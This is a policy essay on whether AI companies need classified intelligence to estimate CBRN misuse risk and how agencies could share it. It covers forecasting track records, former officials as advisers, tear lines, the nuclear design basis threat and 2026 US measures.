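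The analysts were also well calibrated, meaning that events they called 75% likely happened about that often. When they erred, they were too cautious, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their judgments to skeptical managers learn not to overstate them. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, but including these with partial scores raised the average only to 0.090. Their 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and too much caution, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

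Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in their reply, *Judging political judgment*, that 96% of the original forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that more than half had near-perfect scores, a sign that many questions were easy. The best teams in their tournament, who had no classified access, scored about as well over similar periods. The fairest summary of the evidence is probably that skilled amateurs and professional analysts do about equally well on short-term political questions.

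According to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021), most intelligence organizations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser say the same of the American agencies in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Few agencies could therefore say how their accuracy compares with that of outside forecasters. An AI company would usually get no track record with a classified estimate, whereas superforecasters have one.

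### Do these tests resemble a rare attack?

The Canadian analysts' forecasts have little in common with estimates of catastrophic risk. The analysts could choose only 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 or 100%, so they would have had to record the institute's 0.3% chance of an epidemic as either zero or 10%, which is more than thirty times too high. Mandel and Barnes also found that the analysts' accuracy improved if every 10% forecast was changed to zero. That correction is sensible for coups and elections, but it would set most catastrophic risks to zero.

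Mistakes about rare events barely affect Brier scores. If the true yearly chance of an attack is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, her tenfold error worsens her score by an average of (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap between the five readers and the market was 0.006, which was too small to be meaningful but more than seventy times as large as this penalty. A forecaster could therefore win a tournament while being badly wrong about catastrophes. Tetlock and Mellers make a related point, that an analyst whose only mistake was missing a world war should not expect praise.

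Tournament questions also need answers that become public. Stastny and Lehner's market settled its questions mainly from news outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. This works for questions about elections and border clashes, but classified information helps least with those because journalists follow the same events. News outlets may never report whether a laboratory has finished a weapon, so tournaments leave out such questions, where classified access should matter most.

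Forecasters can still help with such questions if they break them into parts, as Righetti's outside reviewers did when they gave a separate value for each step of his model. Researchers can check some of those steps, such as how many novices can grow cells, to learn which forecasters to trust on the others. But accuracy on the steps that can be checked may not extend to the rest. The 15 people who predicted the novice trial best, ten of them superforecasters, gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

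### A forecast from 2005

In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar, who had spent years on programs to secure Soviet weapons, asked 85 specialists in national security and nonproliferation how likely various attacks were somewhere in the world over the next five and ten years. For the ten years to 2015, their average estimates were about 29% for a nuclear attack, 33% for biological, 31% for chemical and 40% for radiological.

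Between the survey and 2015, nobody used a nuclear weapon, and there was no known large-scale biological or radiological attack. A state fighting a civil war carried out a major chemical attack in Eastern Ghouta in 2013. Anyone who took the survey as a warning about nuclear terrorism would say it was far too pessimistic.

The decade without attacks is weaker evidence against the specialists' forecasts than it looks. If their average answers were right and the risks were independent, the chance of ten years without a nuclear, biological or radiological attack was 0.71 × 0.67 × 0.60, or about 29%. A forecaster who gave each attack a 5% chance would have put it at 86%. The outcome therefore favors the lower forecast by about three to one, which is meaningful evidence but far from proof. If the risks rise and fall together, a decade without attacks was more likely on the specialists' figures,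 and the evidence against them is weaker still.

The survey shows how hard it is to learn from such forecasts. Its specialists gave probabilities of roughly one in three, which are easier to test than 0.3%, but ten years were still not enough to settle whether those probabilities were wrong. If an AI company adopted a yearly estimate of 0.3% that was three times too high, it probably would not discover the error from events.

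### What AI companies have done with former officials

AI companies have recruited people who used to read classified intelligence reports. The table lists some prominent appointments and the kind of classified information each person mostly worked with.

| Person | Earlier post | Role | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency | OpenAI's board, from June 2024 | Adversary intelligence, mainly intercepted communications and cyberattacks |
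| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Anthropic's national security advisory council, announced in August 2025 | Adversary intelligence |
| Jill Hruby and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Heads of the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons | The same council | Technical weapons knowledge, mainly nuclear |
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA | The trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, until December 2023 | Research on intelligence and forecasting |

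None of them spent their career mainly on biological weapons, the subject of most of the companies' CBRN thresholds. Someone who spent decades on nuclear warheads can explain how a state hides a program, but may know little more than a well-read outsider about which pathogens another country is working on.

In September 2023, the British government put a serving intelligence official, the head of its signals intelligence agency GCHQ, on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. She could consult current intelligence, but a member of an advisory board is unlikely to pass much of it to the staff who test models.

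OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to supply models for classified government work, for which they need some staff with clearances. Those clearances are of little help in estimating risk, because in the United States a cleared person may see a secret only if their government work requires it. An engineer cleared to install software on a military network has no right to read reports on North Korean laboratories.

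### What they bring, and what they cannot

Former analysts are probably most useful for their sense of what is normal. Suppose a company notices that an account at a foreign military institute keeps asking about toxins. Its staff might suspect a weapons program. A former analyst who had followed such institutes for years would know that many do defensive research, and could say which questions would be odd even for a defensive laboratory.

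Former officials are also used to scrutinizing sources. They tend to ask how many independent sources support a claim, who gains if people believe it, and what analysts would expect to see if it were false. A biologist at an AI company may never have had to ask these questions. The habit is no guarantee, though, since American intelligence agencies neglected the same questions before the invasion of Iraq.

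Former intelligence officials lose their classified access when they leave government. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets agencies make an exception for people who held senior posts by presidential appointment, but only for documents they wrote, reviewed or received while in office, so it gives them no newer intelligence. Their knowledge of adversaries' intentions goes out of date fastest. Someone who left government in January 2025 might have known a good deal about Ali Khamenei's views on a nuclear bomb but nothing useful about the views of his son, which became the important ones a year later.

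Former officials must keep secrets for life, which limits their help in a way that companies may not notice. Suppose a former official has read reliable reports that a certain group abandoned its work on pathogens. If she tells the company that its estimate of this group is too high, she may be revealing what the reports contained. If she says only what she could have concluded from public sources, the company gets her judgment without the intelligence. She may also be unable to separate her judgment from the intelligence in her own mind, just as the five readers struggled to keep their own opinions out of their estimates.

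Outsiders cannot check what a former official says. If two former officials disagree, neither can show the evidence, and the company will probably believe the one who held the higher rank. A commenter on a review by technicalities and colleagues cites experiments in which people gave more weight to information because it was secret. An adviser who hints at things she cannot discuss may benefit from the same bias, even if what she knows is out of date.

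### Conflicts of interest

Companies pay many of these people and also sell to their former agencies. Anthropic presented its council mainly as a way to help the American government and its allies use AI, and only partly as a source of advice on risk. An adviser could gain by playing down a danger that would delay a product, or by exaggerating foreign threats, since a frightened government buys more technology and is less likely to slow down companies at home.

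One reply is that few people understand both secret weapons programs and AI, and a company that refused to hire any of them would make poorly informed estimates. Former officials also have reputations to protect, and some have dealt with conflicts of interest themselves. Matheny, who runs RAND, a research organization that advises governments on AI policy, left Anthropic's trust to avoid a conflict with that work. Others have accepted overlapping roles, including Richard Fontaine, who joined the same trust in June 2025 while he was chief executive of CNAS, which had published its report on AI and biological weapons the year before.

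That reply is a good reason to hire former officials, but not to take their estimates on trust. Disclosing who pays an adviser helps readers only a little, because it does not show which way her estimate is wrong, or by how much. A record of past forecasts would help more. A company could ask its advisers to write down probabilities for events that outsiders can check within a year or two, such as whether inspectors will report a new violation or whether a laboratory trial will find an effect, and score them alongside superforecasters who have no stake in the company. Mandel and Barnes think that pressure from skeptical readers helped to keep the Canadian analysts accurate. A former official who advises in private meetings, and whose forecasts nobody scores, no longer faces that pressure.

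## Is classified intelligence necessary for these estimates, and how could it be shared?

Classified intelligence is probably necessary for estimating how much an AI system would help a particular state, but much less necessary for estimating how much the system adds to the danger from individuals. Agencies might not be able to share this intelligence with AI companies, because the facts that companies most lack are often the ones that would expose a source.

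The argument for necessity has five premises:

1. The harm an AI system adds depends on how often people attempt attacks and on which weapons states and groups already have.
2. Public evidence does not pin these down closely enough.
3. Intelligence agencies know them better.
4. Agencies can pass on what they know.
5. The information would change what a company or government does.

If the first three claims are true, a good estimate needs classified intelligence. Sharing that intelligence is worth the trouble only if the last two are also true. The first claim is close to arithmetic, but someone who gave each of the other four an 80% chance, and thought them independent, would give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

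### Are capability thresholds enough?

A critic can accept the arithmetic and still argue that a company doesn't need to estimate the harm, because it can apply a capability threshold without estimating how many attackers there are.

But the companies still have to choose which actors and weapons the thresholds cover, and that choice depends on beliefs about adversaries. Hersman and Nelson think the companies have chosen badly, and complain that some publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without detailing whether the same models could aid chemical or improvised explosive attacks. Anthropic's June 2026 system card included a chemical exercise, so the complaint is now partly out of date. Hersman and Nelson also write that major companies have backtracked on safety commitments, probably in part because they lack the classified data to fulfill them. They give no evidence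 for this explanation, and competition between companies would explain the backtracking at least as well.

Thresholds can therefore be enough to decide how to guard against a weapon already on a company's list, but they help less in deciding what belongs on it.

### What could the agencies add?

Public evidence on individuals is poor partly because few people are paid to improve it. Police files and sealed sentencing reports could narrow estimates of the attempt rate, and reading them doesn't require a security clearance. More research of this kind would help much less with states. International inspectors still can't say how much of Syria's chemical program is missing, even with the new government's cooperation, so outsiders are unlikely to learn from court records or satellite images whether North Korea has finished a particular biological weapon.

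Intelligence agencies can be wrong fairly often and still know more than the public does. They misjudged the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs and missed Aum Shinrikyo, which is reason to doubt that they know more. But in 2007, American officials identified Syria's reactor from photographs taken inside the building, which no outside analyst had.

Agencies also know the limits of their own knowledge. An AI company might assume that the U.S. government would notice a small group trying to make a virus. If the agencies told the company that they would probably miss such a group, it would have good reason to rely less on the police and more on its own safeguards. That admission would reveal nothing about any adversary, but the agencies might still classify it because it would expose a weakness to attackers.

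### The easiest intelligence to share

An agency can protect its sources by sharing large totals. If it told companies that police and intelligence officers had recorded 40 serious attempts by individuals to obtain a pathogen in 20 years, nobody could work out from that number how it had learned about any one attempt. A statement about a single state is much riskier. If the agency told a company that the state's program could produce an agent but not store it, and this leaked, the state would start questioning the few scientists who knew.

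Intelligence about individuals is therefore the easiest to share, though a well-funded researcher with access to police files might estimate their numbers nearly as well without it. Intelligence about states is the hardest to share, even though companies know the least about them, and this is probably the weakest point in the argument for sharing.

An agency can avoid part of the problem by sharing the implications of a classified fact instead of the fact itself. For example, it could ask a company to block its model from helping with a certain task without giving a reason. The company's safeguards would improve, but its estimate of the risk would not, because it wouldn't know whether the request was based on a known weapons program or an official's hunch.

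### Would it change a decision?

Suppose a safeguard would cost $30 billion a year, mostly in legitimate research that it blocks. An analyst thinks the attempt rate is equally likely to be low or high. The safeguard would prevent $10 billion of harm a year at the low rate and $200 billion at the high rate, for an average of $105 billion. A company that weighed total costs and benefits would therefore adopt it, for an average net gain of $75 billion. If an agency could tell the company the true rate, it would adopt the safeguard only when the rate was high. The average net gain would then be half of $170 billion, or $85 billion, so the intelligence would be worth $10 billion a year.

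If the safeguard cost only $5 billion, the company would adopt it in both cases, and the intelligence would be worth nothing. These numbers are invented, but many existing safeguards, such as refusing a narrow set of questions about pathogens, probably resemble the cheap one. Intelligence is worth more for expensive decisions, such as whether to withhold a model altogether or how much to spend on stopping a foreign state from stealing it.

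### Who wants more sharing, and who doubts it?

Several researchers want the American government to share more, but they differ on what it should share. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships that would merge "the classified intelligence of the state" with the companies' data on suspicious users. CSET argues that government-held intelligence can help with risk assessment but accepts that some of it is too sensitive to share. According to Hersman, CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* recommends sharing more AI information with the industry.

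In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose that the White House make ODNI the "federal fusion point for AI risk information". ODNI would share threat information with AI companies at suitable levels of classification. The memo mostly discusses cyberattacks and rival countries' progress in AI, so the plan would fill the gap on chemical and biological weapons only if it were expanded to include them.

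The main case for relying on public evidence and existing channels comes from Chris Meserole's testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members already share information about threats with one another. He said the hacking skills of the latest models should not have surprised anyone, because they continued a public trend. For example, researchers forecast in early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on a standard programming test a year later, and the leading models ended up scoring about 80%. He thinks policymakers should strengthen existing channels, which would be faster than setting up new institutions.

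This is good evidence that outsiders can follow capability without classified intelligence. It doesn't show that they can follow intent, and Meserole's account of the danger relies on reports of which states' hackers have used AI. Hacking is also common enough for companies to see much of it themselves, whereas hardly anyone has been caught trying to start an epidemic.

CSET favors sharing, but it warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries and argues that outsiders can respond to dangerous capabilities only if they hear about them. Classified estimates are also harder for outsiders to correct, as with Iraq's aluminum tubes. An AI company that based a decision on a secret briefing would be asking its customers and critics to accept a claim they could not check.

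### Three ways to pass on a secret

The most direct method is to give some of a company's staff security clearances. The government investigates them, decides that they need particular information for government work, and briefs them in a secure room. They can't repeat what they hear to uncleared colleagues, so they have to turn it into advice, such as "test the model on toxins first". Colleagues who disagree with the advice will find it hard to argue with evidence they can't see. Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and limited to a small number of American citizens. She suggests a core of cleared experts, along with one-time briefings for other people on a single sensitive subject.

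Tear lines let intelligence reach more people. Suppose the secret part of a report states that an informant at a named institute saw military scientists use a commercial chatbot to interpret failed experiments. Below the tear line, the report might state only that some state weapons scientists use commercial chatbots to interpret failed experiments. A company could respond by testing how well its model does this. It would not learn which state was involved, how many scientists there were, or that the claim came from one person.

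In the third method, the government tests the model and shares the result without the reasons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, does this with Anthropic's models. Its specialists can recognize a dangerous answer because they know the classified facts. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the NNSA had also given it a list of warning signs in conversations about nuclear weapons, in a form Anthropic's technical staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, and reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

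The NNSA example is the best evidence that classified information can improve a company's safeguards without leaving the government. But that information is technical weapons knowledge, so the tests don't establish the baseline.

| Method | What the company gets | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Advice from a few people who have seen the intelligence | The evidence, except through those people |
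| Tear line | A general claim about adversaries | The source and often the scale |
| Government testing | A verdict or a list of warning signs | The questions, the grading and the reasons |

Errors in classified government testing can go unnoticed by outsiders. Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs three departments to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has the central role. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to a model, but they can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, according to Breaking Defense (2026). According to a proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, nobody is equipped to catch errors in the process,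 and federally funded research centers should act as outside assessors. Their staff could hold clearances, so they could check the tests without making them public.

### The AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman's proposal is the most detailed plan for sharing adversary intelligence with AI companies. She wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, in which government analysts and company staff would work with classified intelligence and company data together. It would start with biological threats and have six main tasks:

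- share classified and company-sensitive threat data day to day
- write risk assessments that use this data, with priority for CBRN weapons
- test models against classified information
- give companies a regular channel for reporting dangerous behavior by users
- judge whether publishing certain scientific data would help an attacker
- send out warnings in a crisis.

Companies have reasons to be wary of sharing data with the government, so Hersman proposes several safeguards. Regulators and police could not use the shared data to punish companies, and companies that took part in good faith would have some protection from lawsuits. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or carry out law enforcement. Companies would submit suspicious patterns and dangerous prompts, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets.

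The last rule protects privacy, but it would make it harder for the center to estimate the attempt rate. If three companies each reported an account asking how to spread the same toxin, the center could not easily tell whether the accounts belonged to three people or one. A company that believed a particular user was about to attack would still have to call the police.

Export-control law is a serious obstacle to sharing because it restricts the transfer of information that could help someone make certain weapons. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. A company that found its model explaining a controlled technique could break the law by describing the problem to a rival whose safety team included a foreign engineer. Hersman points out that keeping quiet is then safer for the company. She thinks Congress may have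 to change the rules.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle. Rival companies that pool information can appear to be colluding, but American regulators said in 2014 that well-designed sharing about cyber threats can be legal, and in 2015 Congress passed a statute protecting companies that share such information. Meserole opposes starting new channels from scratch and asks for clear guidance on export controls and antitrust.

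Hersman argues, in reply to people who prefer existing channels, that those channels lack the necessary legal powers, secure computers and cleared staff. That is true of the Frontier Model Forum. Some leading developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, are also not among the Forum's six members. But a new center would have no intelligence of its own. If American agencies know little about a biological program, the center could only get that limited information to companies faster.

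### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators already give private companies the benefit of secret intelligence without sharing the intelligence itself. They do this through a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes one for civilian power reactors, and the companies that own the reactors pay for the guards, barriers and alarms.

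The NRC's staff first read reports from intelligence agencies and the police and study attacks around the world, including those on other kinds of targets. They decide which features a plausible attack on an American reactor could have, such as the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of a vehicle bomb. The commissioners then decide what to require.

The general description is public, in section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations. It covers well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may have help from an employee, and may use a cyberattack or a vehicle bomb on land or water. The regulation leaves out the numbers. For reactors, the NRC puts them in restricted documents that security managers can read without a security clearance if they pass a background check and their work requires it.

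Each company writes a security plan to defeat these attackers, and the NRC reviews it. At least once every three years, a team of mock attackers tries to break into the plant while inspectors watch. A plant can fail this test even if its written plan seemed sound.

Suppose one secret report describes a plot by five people and another a plot by twelve, and the NRC decides that nuclear plants must be able to defeat eight attackers. Plant managers learn that number but nothing about either plot, and an attacker who stole the document could not trace the number back to an informant.

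The number is also partly a judgment about cost. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC had strengthened the description after the September 11 attacks. The auditors found that NRC staff had shown a draft to the nuclear industry and later removed some weapons the industry objected to. They thought this created at least the appearance that industry had influenced the threat assessment. They found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat.

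Some threats are left to the government. Under a 1967 rule, reactor owners don't have to defend against attacks by foreign states, and in 2007 the NRC declined to add aircraft attacks to the description.

### Would it suit AI models?

An equivalent for AI might describe two people, one with a doctorate in biology, who have $100,000, a year of free evenings, several accounts and some skill at getting past filters. A developer would have to show that its safeguards kept such a pair from getting significant help. Testers would act as the pair, as mock attackers do when testing a reactor's security.

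At present each company decides for itself which attackers are realistic. Officials who had read the intelligence could make that choice once for every company and write a description of the attackers that staff could use without clearances. The companies would then all measure uplift for the same attackers, so outsiders could compare their results.

But a reactor's guards protect one site, while a person refused by one chatbot can try another, and American regulators can't impose the standard on foreign open-weight models. The threat from AI misuse also changes faster. The NRC ordered plants to meet its stronger requirements in April 2003 and finished the permanent rule in 2007. A description of an AI user written four years ago would be of little use now.

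A design basis threat is also a standard, so it specifies what a company must defend against but not how likely the attack is. A company that met it would still not know whether its model added $10 billion or $100 billion of expected harm a year. Officials would need some view of the attempt rate to decide how strong the imagined attackers should be, and companies would have to trust the officials' judgment.

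The rule that leaves foreign states to the government would create a serious gap if AI regulators copied it, because a state can use a chatbot through ordinary accounts or steal the model. The approach could work well for lone attackers and small groups, but it would leave states to the intelligence agencies, which might then have to warn a company about a particular program.

Someone would also need the authority to write and enforce the description. The NRC can order a reactor to close, but Congress has passed no law broadly regulating AI. CSET has suggested making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the authoritative source of guidance on intolerable risks. That would be a start, although companies could ignore the guidance.

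### What the United States did in 2026

The White House took several steps on AI and intelligence in 2026, but none clearly gives companies intelligence about who wants chemical or biological weapons.

| Date | Measure | Main flow of information | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on advanced models | Developers to the government, for secret tests | The tests cover hacking |
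| June 5 | Presidential memorandum on AI and national security | Possibly agencies to companies | Not mentioned |
| October 15 | Charter of the Super Intelligence Force | Companies to the government | Scientific advisers will report on biosecurity |

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies. These "may include sharing threat intelligence", joint testing and help with vetting staff. The stated purpose is to protect American AI technology, for example from rivals who train their own models on American models' answers. Hersman argues that agencies could set up her proposed center as part of this work, but she describes the White House's guidance as focused on cyber threats. By December no agency appeared to have announced a partnership for sharing intelligence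 on chemical or biological weapons.

In the memorandum, Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat-intelligence sharing. A company in a dispute with the government might therefore need an exception to receive intelligence.

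Within a week, on June 12, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Hersman. Anthropic objected that the cause was a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that worked only in limited circumstances. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the lack of a "shared factual basis" and thinks the government's conduct looked punitive and arbitrary. She was arguing for a center that would supply such a basis, so she had a reason to see the episode as a failure of information sharing. Still, the episode gave every developer a reason to hesitate before reporting a weakness, such as a jailbreak involving toxins, because the government might then force it to withdraw its main product.

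In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI group called the Super Intelligence Force (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The appointment partly matches what Rosen and Covino wanted, since Clayton's office now has a leading role in AI policy. But under the group's planned reporting system, information would go mainly from companies to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system will collect early warnings of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, and that the group's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification". The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

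The new group also lacks the firewall that Hersman considers essential. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission and heads the group's committee on law enforcement. Clayton said that the commission or the Justice Department would act on any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI prosecutions and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors may be right to want this information, but companies will probably report less if they have to report to people who could prosecute them.

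Clayton's two jobs could also affect the intelligence. He oversees the agencies that would judge how dangerous AI misuse is, and he leads a group that Trump created to keep America ahead in AI. He has publicly opposed a pause in AI development. There is no public evidence that he has changed any assessment. But if ODNI reported that few groups were interested in biological weapons, outsiders could not tell whether intelligence or AI policy had shaped that conclusion.

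Most of the political pressure on the group concerns hacking. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter to Clayton in November urging a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats, with examples from banks, websites and Japanese companies. Officials see such attacks every week, but a biological threat may produce no incidents that a letter could cite.

The government has meanwhile cut some of the staff who would supply intelligence on these weapons. In August 2025 Gabbard, Clayton's predecessor, announced that she would cut ODNI's workforce by more than 40% and fold its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other parts of the office. The center had coordinated the agencies' work on the spread of CBRN weapons. Its analysts may be doing the same work under another name, and removing a layer of coordination could speed it up. But an AI company would now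 have a harder time finding the American official responsible for intelligence on biological weapons.
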